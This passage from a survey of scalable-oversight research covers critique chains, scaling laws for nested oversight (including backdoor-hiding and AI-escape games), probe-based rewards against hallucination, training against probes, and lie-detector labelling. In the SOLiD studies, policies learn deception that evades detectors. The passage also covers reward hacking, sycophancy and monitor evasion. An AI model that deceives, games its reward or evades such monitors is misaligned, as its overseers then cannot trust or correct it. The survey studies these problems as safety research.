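Saunders and colleagues suggested that a further level might use critics of critics. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) examines this idea. Its hypothesis is that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, just as checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A person who can't assess an answer might then be able to assess a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

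The researchers tried such chains with people evaluating other people's work, people evaluating a model's work, and models evaluating models. They report that the results support the hypothesis, including for a third layer of criticism in the experiments where people evaluated other people's work.

The idea is plausible when each layer narrows the question, as in a debate. But the answer could still be wrong for a reason nobody has raised, so a judge can decide the last layer correctly and still be wrong about the answer.

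A longer chain of criticism is also different from a second level of recursive reward modelling. One model can write the whole chain without further training, whereas Leike and colleagues wanted people to use each trained assistant to train the next.

### The odds for a chain of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. In this chain, which the paper calls nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model.

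The estimate uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G in some game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of language models play four games, and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared these ratings with each model's general strength, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They treated skill at a game as flat until a language model is strong enough to play, then rising in a straight line as general strength increases, and finally levelling off.

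For a chain of n steps, they divide the gap in general strength into n equal parts, calculate the overseer's chance of success at each step and multiply these chances together. Adding steps makes each one smaller and easier, but the whole chain fails if any step does.

Suppose that overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so an overseer has a 400-point lead over an opponent of the same general strength. Suppose also that skill at the game rises point for point with general strength. The aim is to oversee a model 400 points stronger than the overseer.

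| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

When the overseer starts with a lead, two steps succeed more often than one or four. Without that lead, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. An intermediate level therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer.

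Engels and colleagues applied the calculation to their four games, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of villagers, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
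| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, and its estimated success rate is hardly better than that. More promisingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judge because they also faced each other.

The models played only single steps, so the figures for whole chains are calculations. These are based on the assumptions that the steps are independent and that winning one game is enough to make the stronger model a trustworthy overseer in the next. The games involved no training. The researchers also prompted the opponents to deceive, whereas a helper in recursive reward modelling may be honest but mistaken.

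The figure for Backdoor Code is also hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The figure may depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models that played. Stronger attackers weren't any better at hiding a working backdoor. They won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and this source of improvement should run out once nearly all their backdoors work.

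## Can a model's internal representations supply the reward?

Recursive reward modelling needs assistants that explain what is wrong with an answer, but Saunders and colleagues found that a model can sometimes detect a flaw without explaining it. Through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, a developer can instead read a signal of the flaw directly from the model's computation and use it in training.

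### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as toxicity or doubt about a fact. Many features behave roughly like directions, so the further the activations lie in a feature's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

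A probe is a small classifier that reads such a pattern. To train one to recognise false claims, a developer runs a model on many claims, records its activations and labels each claim true or false from an outside source. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are the parameters the probe learns. The output p estimates the probability that the claim is false. The language model itself doesn't change.

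A probe can learn anything that separates its training examples. If most of the false claims are about obscure people, the probe may learn to detect obscurity and miss false claims about famous people.

A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 700 of every 1,000 claims it gives a 0.7 probability of being false are in fact false. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but makes a well-calibrated probe poorly calibrated. Order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but a developer who wants to flag every claim with at least a 70% chance of being false also needs good calibration.

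### Why a model may not state its doubts

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* suggested several reasons why a model might represent a claim as doubtful and write it anyway. The model also writes fiction, so it may not reliably identify when a task calls for facts. Its training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking facts takes a lot of work. Or the part of the model that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the claim.

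In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how a reward can make a model's answers differ from what it represents internally. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles where it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Answering "yes" earned a reward even without a proof, while "no" earned one only with a valid justification. When the sure reward for "yes" exceeded the average reward for attempting a justification, the model usually learned to answer "yes" even when the conclusion didn't follow. On the simpler puzzles, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's activations.

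### Three uses in training

The most direct use of a probe is to make its score the reward, or subtract the score from another reward as a penalty.

A probe can also label training examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had the small model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier did the labelling. The text classifier had an advantage because it had also labelled the probe's training data and measured the final toxicity. With one training run and 100 test prompts, a difference of three replies means little. Other researchers have similarly used lie detectors to label answers.

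A developer can instead keep the probe out of training and use it only as a monitor. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that often found signs of reward hacking in a model's activations before they appeared in its output, although the researchers tested it on only one benchmark. The policy gets no reward for fooling such a monitor, so the monitor should stay reliable for longer than a probe used in training. Internal signals can also help a developer audit the training signal.

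### Teaching a model to correct its own claims

Goodfire used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The researchers started with LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemma-3-12B answered each training question four times. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted about five million checkable claims from the answers and checked each one twice with a web search. About 23% of the claims were unsupported, or roughly 15 per answer.

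Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim as if a grader had flagged it. It could keep the claim, correct it, or retract it by expressing uncertainty. Gemini graded these responses, again using web search. It found that 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions properly identified the error.

The researchers trained four probes on this data. One finds where each claim begins and ends. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false, and reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out examples. The other two predict whether Gemini would accept a correction or a retraction.

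A reinforcement learning step then works as follows.

1. The policy answers a question. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer, and the first two probes flag claims with at least a 70% estimated probability of being false.
2. The policy writes 32 responses to each claim selected from those flagged.
3. Frozen Gemma, acting as an ordinary AI judge, screens the responses. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and one that is vague or maintains the claim earns zero.
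4. The correction or retraction probe scores the remaining responses. The score is the estimated probability that the response succeeded.
5. The update favours responses that earned more than the average for the same claim, with a KL penalty.

Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the researchers rewarded them less. They subtracted a penalty λ from the retraction score, then multiplied the result by 0.65. The penalty rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. If the share is 60%, λ rises by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04 in one step. With λ = 0.04, a retraction that scores 0.8 receives a reward of (0.8 − 0.04) × 0.65 ≈ 0.49, about the same as a correction that scores 0.5.

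### Why the reward comes from a frozen model

The probes read the activations of the frozen copy as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, an update could raise the score by changing how the policy represents a false claim, without removing the claim from the answer. Because the copy is frozen, the same text always gets the same score, so an update can raise the score only by changing what the policy writes.

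The drawback of this protection is that the reward depends only on the text. If the policy learns to deceive during training, the frozen copy won't represent the policy's intention unless the text reveals it. This makes the set-up similar to an ordinary reward model, except that the developer trains only the small probe and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The policy can still learn to use wording that the probe scores too highly, as it can with any judge.

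Goodfire found little sign of this over 360 training steps. According to Gemini's grading, the share of correctly flagged errors that the policy fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. At least in this experiment, the probes also still worked equally well on the trained policy's own activations. When they chose the best of 32 responses, about 55% of their choices succeeded, whichever model's activations they read.

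### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions, is for the trained policy combined with a monitor that keeps running after training. When the monitor flags a claim, the policy writes 32 responses. The system selects the action that appears in most of them, inserts the highest-scoring response with that action into the answer, and lets the policy continue.

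These figures are averages over three runs.

| System | False claims written per answer | False claims fixed or retracted | True claims wrongly changed or retracted | Errors left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Original Gemma with the monitor, one response per claim | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
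| Trained policy with the monitor, best of 32 responses | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

Training the policy accounts for 10 percentage points, because it reduces false claims from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer without a monitor. Inserting the responses into the text adds 35 points by reducing false claims to 9.6. The policy no longer builds on an error that was corrected early, and the correction may also make it more careful. The last 13 points come from responses that resolve an error, minus the harm they do to true claims.

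The full system resolved 22% of the errors it flagged by fixing them and another 36% by retracting them, so the reader more often learned that a claim was unreliable than what the right answer was.

The trained policy with best-of-32 also never maintained a true claim that the monitor had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma did so in 38% of cases. The reward probably explains this difference, since maintaining a claim always earned zero.

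In about 3% of answers, the interventions disrupted the text. For example, the policy correctly described the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

Other side effects were small. The trained policy made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

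### Is this evidence for probe rewards?

More than half of the 58% reduction in errors doesn't depend on using probes as rewards. The original Gemma already made 31% fewer errors when the probes only monitored it and the system inserted its responses to flagged claims. Without the monitor, the trained policy made 10% fewer errors. Even that reduction seems to be a side effect, because the training rewarded responses to flagged claims and not the original answers.

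The remaining gain is substantial, and most of it comes from the reward training. With only one response per flagged claim, the trained policy and monitor together reduced errors by 57%, so choosing the best of 32 added very little. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training data, which reduced errors by 39% with the monitor running, although they ran it only once. Reinforcement learning on the probes' scores therefore seems to have taught the policy something it didn't learn by imitation from the same data.

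The activations may not have been essential. The two reward probes learned from about 630,000 responses that Gemini had graded. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels might have done as well, but the published experiments don't include one.

They do compare the probes with Gemma grading its own responses from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 responses by the original model, the probes' choices resolved 34% of the errors and Gemma's 22%, compared with 17% for a single response. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information it doesn't use when grading. But the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, while Gemma had only a prompt. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the policy hallucinate more, but the researchers didn't repeat that run with the final method because of its cost.

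Gemini also graded the final answers, so errors that it consistently misses wouldn't show up in the results. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which is reassuring, but an independent grader would be better. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability work, and it advertises Silico, its platform for designing models, on the page that presents the findings.

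### The 90-fold saving

Scoring responses with the probes and the frozen model cost about 90 times less than a web search for every response would have. Over 300 steps, training required rewards for 32,768 × 300 ≈ 9.8 million responses. Scoring them with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, at $35 per thousand searches. The probes and the frozen model took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost about $3,800 at $2.40 per GPU-hour.

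This comparison leaves out the cost of training the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 responses for the two reward probes. At one search per response, that adds about $23,000, so the saving on a single run would be closer to 13-fold. The saving approaches 90-fold only if the developer reuses the probes for many runs. But the estimate for Gemini covers only search fees, so the real saving could be larger.

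For scalable oversight, it matters more that the judgements of what was true still came from outside the model. Gemini could look up whether a claim was true, and the probes could then reproduce its verdicts with little compute. For questions that nobody can check, a developer would have to train the probes on easier questions and hope that they still worked on the harder ones.

### Reading the policy while it changes

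*goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a common objection to this approach. If training penalises a model for "bad thoughts" that an interpretability tool detects, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the tool can't detect. The developer could then no longer use the tool for monitoring either. The author isn't sure whether the methods Goodfire is developing avoid this.

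A frozen reader avoids the most direct version of the problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the riskier alternative, in which the probes read the policy's own activations and training changes those activations to lower the probes' scores. Models that readily answered harmful requests learned to satisfy a frozen probe almost perfectly but kept giving harmful answers.

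The researchers then refitted the probes after every update, using the same labelled texts but the policy's new activations. This raised honesty in Qwen3-14B from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. They measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. They also used these prompts to choose the best point in training, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

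New probes trained after the run still detected dishonesty with an AUC of at least 0.98. This is evidence against the claim that such training must destroy a developer's ability to monitor a model. However, the probes' examples of dishonesty came from models instructed to deceive, and a model that deceives without being instructed to might represent dishonesty differently.

A probe also doesn't specify what a good answer is. The models trained against harmfulness rarely refused a request openly and often produced broken or irrelevant text. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

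### Other internal rewards

Several other methods use internal signals to improve reasoning. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) trains a small reward model on signals from a model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence each new one. The reward model's score adjusts the task reward, so two solutions that look identical can receive different rewards. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe on the policy's activations predicts how much reward the policy will receive on a problem. Training compares the actual reward with this prediction, but an automatic check still determines the reward.

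Some rewards use the policy's own confidence without a probe. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists rewards based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and on agreement with the model's majority answer. These rewards need no labels, but a policy that makes the same mistake every time would receive full reward.

No independent replication of the hallucination result seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In the closest related test, *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used a similar probe on a frozen model to stop models from continuing to "reason" after reaching an answer. To label examples, Parekh and Goyal interrupted solutions after each step, asked for the answer, and treated everything after the first correct answer as padding. During training, a solution with a high padding score received no reward, even if its answer was correct.

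On programming problems, the share of solutions that the probe classified as padded fell from 27% to 8%. GPT-4.1, which wasn't given the probe's scores, also classified more solutions as free of padding (73%, up from 49%). A simple length penalty made padding more common, so the probe did more than favour short solutions.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0% on grade-school mathematics and stayed the same on general knowledge questions. On the programming problems, Parekh and Goyal report an increase from 30% to 37%, but this compares the best points reached during training. At the end of training, the policy solved 18.3% of the test problems with the probe filter and 21.4% without it. The difference is four problems out of 131, which could easily be chance.

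## Does adding a lie detector to the labelling step make models honest?

A developer can also use a probe during training to choose which of the policy's answers an expert should check, rather than to score them. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a method of this kind, SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors), at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. SOLiD produced mostly honest policies in some runs and mostly deceptive ones in others, depending on how accurate the detector was and how the policy learned from the labels.

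### From a flag to a preference

SOLiD assumes that expert labellers reliably prefer the truth but are expensive, while cheap labellers, such as non-experts or weaker models, mistake plausible lies for the truth.

1. The expert marks a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a lie detector on them. The detector is a linear probe that reads the original model's activations at the end of a response.
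2. The detector scores every response in a much larger dataset, which has two responses to each prompt.
3. The expert scores the responses that the detector flags, and the cheap labeller scores the rest.
4. The two scores in each pair determine how likely each response is to become the preferred one.
5. The developer trains the policy on these preferences. The detector plays no further part in training.

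Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed scores. A truthful response gets 1 from either labeller. A deceptive response gets −1 from the expert but 2 from the cheap labeller. If the scores in a pair are R_d for the deceptive response and R_t for the truthful one, the label favours the deceptive response with probability

exp(R_d) / (exp(R_d) + exp(R_t)).

This is 73% for a lie that the detector missed and 12% for one that it flagged. (Cundy and Gleave report 5% for flagged lies, but their formula gives 12%.)

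SOLiD therefore doesn't remove the incentive to deceive. When the detector misses a lie, the cheap labeller sees only a convincing response and usually prefers it to a truthful one.

### When does lying pay?

The detector's true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that it flags. If this detection rate is t, a lie earns on average

−1 · t + 2 · (1 − t) = 2 − 3t,

while the truth always earns 1. Lying therefore pays if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 20%, a lie earns 1.4. At 80% it earns −0.4, and at 99% it earns −0.97.

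In practice, honesty required a detection rate much higher than a third, because a policy may learn to evade a detector that influences its training. The relevant rate is the share of the policy's own lies that the detector catches. If it catches 70% of the lies in the dataset but only 10% of those the trained policy tells, the policy's lies receive an average reward of 1.7.

The same formula shows why a developer might want a detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. An expert has to label about 3,000 responses to find 300 lies for training the detector. Trained on this little data, Cundy and Gleave's detector caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of truthful responses. At those rates, the expert would also have to label 9,600 flagged lies and 5,400 flagged truthful responses, for a total of 18,000 labels. Under the formula, lies would earn −0.4.

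If the expert checked 18,000 responses at random instead, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and lying would earn an average reward of 1.55. (Cundy and Gleave give 1.475, but the conclusion is the same.) The detector's advantage over random checks depends on lies being fairly rare. If half of all responses were lies, the detector would flag so many responses that checking the same number at random would also make honesty earn more reward than lying.

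### DolusChat

To test the method, Cundy and Gleave created DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations written by commercial language models. Each conversation gives an AI assistant a role and several facts, including one it might have a reason to hide. A user asks a question, and the dataset includes one truthful and one deceptive response.

In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies any problem.

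Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the dataset to train and calibrate the detector, 90% for preference learning and 5% for the final test. They defined a response as deceptive if the facts in the conversation directly contradict it. GPT-4o used this definition to judge the trained policies' responses and agreed with the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

### What made the policies honest

Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), lists three conditions under which lie detectors reduced deception: a high detection rate, a training method with little exploration, and strong KL regularisation.

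The detection rate mattered most with GRPO. The trained policy deceived in 8% of its responses when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The change was abrupt, with deception exceeding 85% in runs where the detection rate was below roughly 70%, although the average lie in the dataset would still have received less reward than the truth.

Exploration means trying new responses during training, as the policy does with GRPO. DPO involves hardly any, because it learns from the dataset's fixed pairs and never scores the policy's own responses. At realistic detection rates, DPO policies deceived less than 25% of the time, and deception rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns how often the labels favour lies overall but can't easily learn which lies the detector misses.

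These DPO results are less impressive when compared with the original Llama model, which already deceived in 22% of its responses. Many of those responses contained a trivial lie or answered a prompt in which outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. One DPO policy, trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies, deceived in 15 of 100 test responses. DPO therefore seems mainly to have stopped the model from becoming more deceptive, whereas GRPO with an accurate detector made it clearly more honest. DPO also tends to produce weaker models than methods that explore, so a developer who chooses it for safety may lose some performance.

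With GRPO, the size of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected deception in around 90% of responses, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. At a detection rate of about 90%, its size mattered much less. With DPO, the size of the penalty made no significant difference.

The penalty had failed to prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments with AI judges. It probably worked better here because it kept the policy close to a model that was already mostly honest. It would not help if the starting model were deceptive.

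A stronger reward model made honesty harder to achieve. In their GRPO experiments, Cundy and Gleave normally trained the reward model on the preference labels. When they instead trained it on the exact scores behind those labels, the policy needed a more accurate detector to become honest. This is a reason to worry about larger models, whose reward models might learn the labellers' weaknesses from fewer examples.

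### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (June 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the test to much larger models. They trained five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and continually adjusted the KL penalty so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting point.

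The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all responses that are deceptive and that the detector misses at a fixed threshold. When the detector used for labelling caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. In both families, the decline was clear only at high detection rates.

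Using a larger model did not make up for a poor detector. In runs where the models generated their own training responses and the detector caught only 60% to 64% of lies, the trained 8B Llama model deceived on 84% of test prompts and the 70B model on 78%.

The detectors were accurate at every model size, with an AUC above 0.98, and tended to improve as the models grew. For every model with more than 1 billion parameters, when the detector was set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses. This makes a high detection rate practical, at least when the detector's training data resembles the responses it has to check.

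It is less clear that better detectors explain the fall in deception, because larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. In a statistical analysis, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a policy's initial level of deception predicted its final level about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the larger models' lower initial deception offset this.

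The detector still seems to have helped. At detection rates of 90% or more, reinforcement learning brought the larger models' undetected deception below its starting level. But the lowest detection rate in the study was about 60%. Without a run at each size that used no detector, we can't tell how much of the trend would have appeared anyway.

The true rate for the largest model could also be noticeably higher or lower than 14%, because the researchers ran few experiments at that size and GPT-4o's verdicts on deception disagreed with people's in 14% of cases.

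The follow-up therefore gives some evidence that SOLiD can work as models grow, but the method still needs an accurate detector.

### Detectors trained on other data

A developer may have no labelled lies from the task itself and have to train the detector on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, the honesty benchmark, and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements. They then applied these detectors to DolusChat, with thresholds set to catch 90% of lies.

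| Detector's training data | Truthful Llama responses wrongly flagged | Truthful Qwen responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The policies ended up about as honest as with the DolusChat detector, because a false alarm only sends a truthful response to the expert, who approves it. But more false alarms mean more work for the expert, who would have to review 180 out of 60,000 truthful responses at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and 40,200 at 67%.

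The source of the detector's training responses also matters. Commercial models wrote the original DolusChat responses, and a detector trained on those responses did badly on responses from the model being trained. With the 8B Llama model, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful responses when set to a high detection rate. Training the detector on the model's own responses largely fixed this. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to match the detector's training data to the data they will use for fine-tuning, and consider this the most important single choice.

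Setting the threshold is also difficult on a new task. The researchers knew which DolusChat responses were lies, so they could measure the detection rate directly. A developer with no labelled lies from the new task couldn't tell whether a detector was catching 90% of them or 60%, and with GRPO that difference could determine whether the policy becomes honest or deceptive.

### Removing the expert

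SOLiD-Defer is a cheaper version that rejects every flagged response without asking the expert. If the detector caught 80% of 60,000 lies and wrongly flagged 1% of 60,000 truthful responses, SOLiD-Defer would save 48,600 expert labels. The developer still needs an expert to label the detector's training data.

Truthful responses now also lose reward when the detector flags them. If the false positive rate is f, a truthful response gets an average reward of 1 − 2f. Suppose the detector catches 99% of lies but also flags half of all truthful responses. The average reward is then 0 for a truthful response and −0.97 for a lie, so training still favours honesty, although it penalises many honest responses.

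In Cundy and Gleave's first tests of this version, deception rose again when the detection rate was above 90%, and they suspected false positives were the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this rise. At detection rates of 90% or more, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% with both versions. SOLiD-Defer also remained effective with a MASK-trained detector that wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues still recommend it mainly when false positives are rare, which seems sensible given the conflicting results.

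### How realistic are the lies?

In DolusChat, anyone who reads the whole conversation can spot the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting "somewhat contrived" and expect that a monitor reading only the text would do better than their probes. The experiments therefore test how a detector's labels affect a policy, but not whether activations can reveal deception that a careful reader would miss. Detecting that kind of deception is the main reason to use a probe for scalable oversight.

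The simulated labelling is also simpler than real labelling, because every pair contains one truthful and one deceptive response, whereas real preference data often compares two honest responses of different quality. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers need cheap labellers to judge which of two honest responses is more useful. DolusChat has no measure of usefulness, and the follow-up didn't test the models' general capabilities, so a policy could have become more honest and less helpful without the researchers noticing.

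The test is probably harsher than reality in one respect. The cheap labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, on every topic. Real labellers are presumably fooled less often, which would weaken the incentive to deceive. But the simulated expert always recognises a lie, whereas real experts make mistakes.

Most of the deceptive responses came from models instructed to write them. The follow-up partly addressed this by having the Llama models generate their own responses. Between 27% and 29% of the resulting lies appeared without an instruction to deceive. At 70B, the policies trained on this data were about as honest as before. But the responses still came from role-plays in which the assistant had an obvious reason to hide something.

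A high detection rate on DolusChat may therefore be weak evidence of how many lies a detector would catch from a model that deceives to pursue its own aims. Activation-based detectors already tend to be less accurate on models that learned to lie through training than on models instructed to lie.

Both studies also started with models already trained to be honest, and neither covered reasoning models or RLVR. The follow-up kept each policy fairly close to its starting point, and it acknowledges that very aggressive reinforcement learning might move a policy further. Since staying close to an honest model was one of the conditions for success, longer training could make honesty harder to maintain even with an equally accurate detector.

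## Can interpretability find faults in the training signal itself?

SOLiD uses a detector to decide which labels the policy learns from, so the policy can learn to evade the detector. A developer can instead keep interpretability findings out of the reward and use them only for inspection, either to examine the training data and reward model before training or to audit the policy afterwards.

### Persona vectors

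Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors at Anthropic in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. As Lambert explains, an automated procedure can find the direction from a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure prompts the model both to show the trait and to avoid it, then takes the difference in average activations between the two cases.

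The vector can flag training examples that are likely to change the model's character. An example's score is

s = (h_train − h_own) · v / |v|,

where v is the persona vector, h_train is the model's average activation on the answer in the training data, and h_own is its average activation on the answer it would have written itself. Suppose a flattering answer in the data measures 2.4 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer measures 0.3. The score is 2.1, so training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer also measured 2.4, the score would be zero, because the example would teach it nothing new about flattery.

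Researchers can test such a prediction by fine-tuning a model on the data and observing its behaviour. *DataShield* (2026) did this with a related method, which looks for harmless-looking examples that make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. The method uses the activation at the prompt's last token as an approximation, to avoid generating the model's own answer to every prompt. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the selected data and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. They also compared the scores of whole datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were, a weaker test because it involves no training.

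Screening happens before training, so it also depends on the direction keeping its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found some support for this in the open model OLMo 3 7B. Adding vectors from early in pretraining to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behaviour for all four traits tested.

A developer has to name a trait before screening for it, so persona vectors don't help much in finding faults in the data that nobody has thought of.

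### What does preference data reward?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a list of suspected faults. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to describe each long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a fixed set.

1. An embedding model turns each of the two answers in a preference pair into a list of numbers. The SAE learns to reconstruct the difference between the lists from 32 features, with about four active for each pair.
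2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method drops the feature if the results don't match its activity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being the preferred one, with the difference in length held constant.

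The SAE takes embeddings of the text as input, not activations from the policy or the judge. It therefore analyses the data itself and would work equally well on preferences from an AI labeller.

Movva and colleagues applied it to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
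| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 points |

Developers often mix such datasets, which can be a problem. In the first two rows, for example, one dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests, while the other penalises refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

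Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict which answer people had preferred. The average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where people had also explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

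The regression finds correlations, so people may prefer answers with headings only because better answers tend to have more of them. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from the data either way, so the correlation is worth knowing about even if it isn't causal.

The most useful test was relabelling the harmful LMArena examples, which raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 37% without lowering general performance. A policy trained with the corrected reward model would probably be safer too, but RewardBench 2 doesn't measure that.

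### Inside the reward model

A reward model can also learn something its data doesn't clearly show. In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied SAEs to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the features that most raised or lowered its scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an SAE into the reward model, so each score comes from a small number of features.

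In an invented example, an answer scores 2.2, of which 1.0 comes from a feature for citing sources and 1.2 from one for praising the user. A developer could see that more than half of the reward came from flattery and correct the reward model before training a policy on it. This works only if the features are labelled accurately. It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose language model that writes out a verdict, because such a judge doesn't compute its score as a simple sum.

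The policy may in turn learn something different from what the reward model rewards. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, also from 2024, trained probes on a fine-tuned model's activations to estimate the feedback an output would have received, then compared these estimates with the true feedback. A large difference would suggest that the policy had learned the feedback incorrectly.

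### The auditing game

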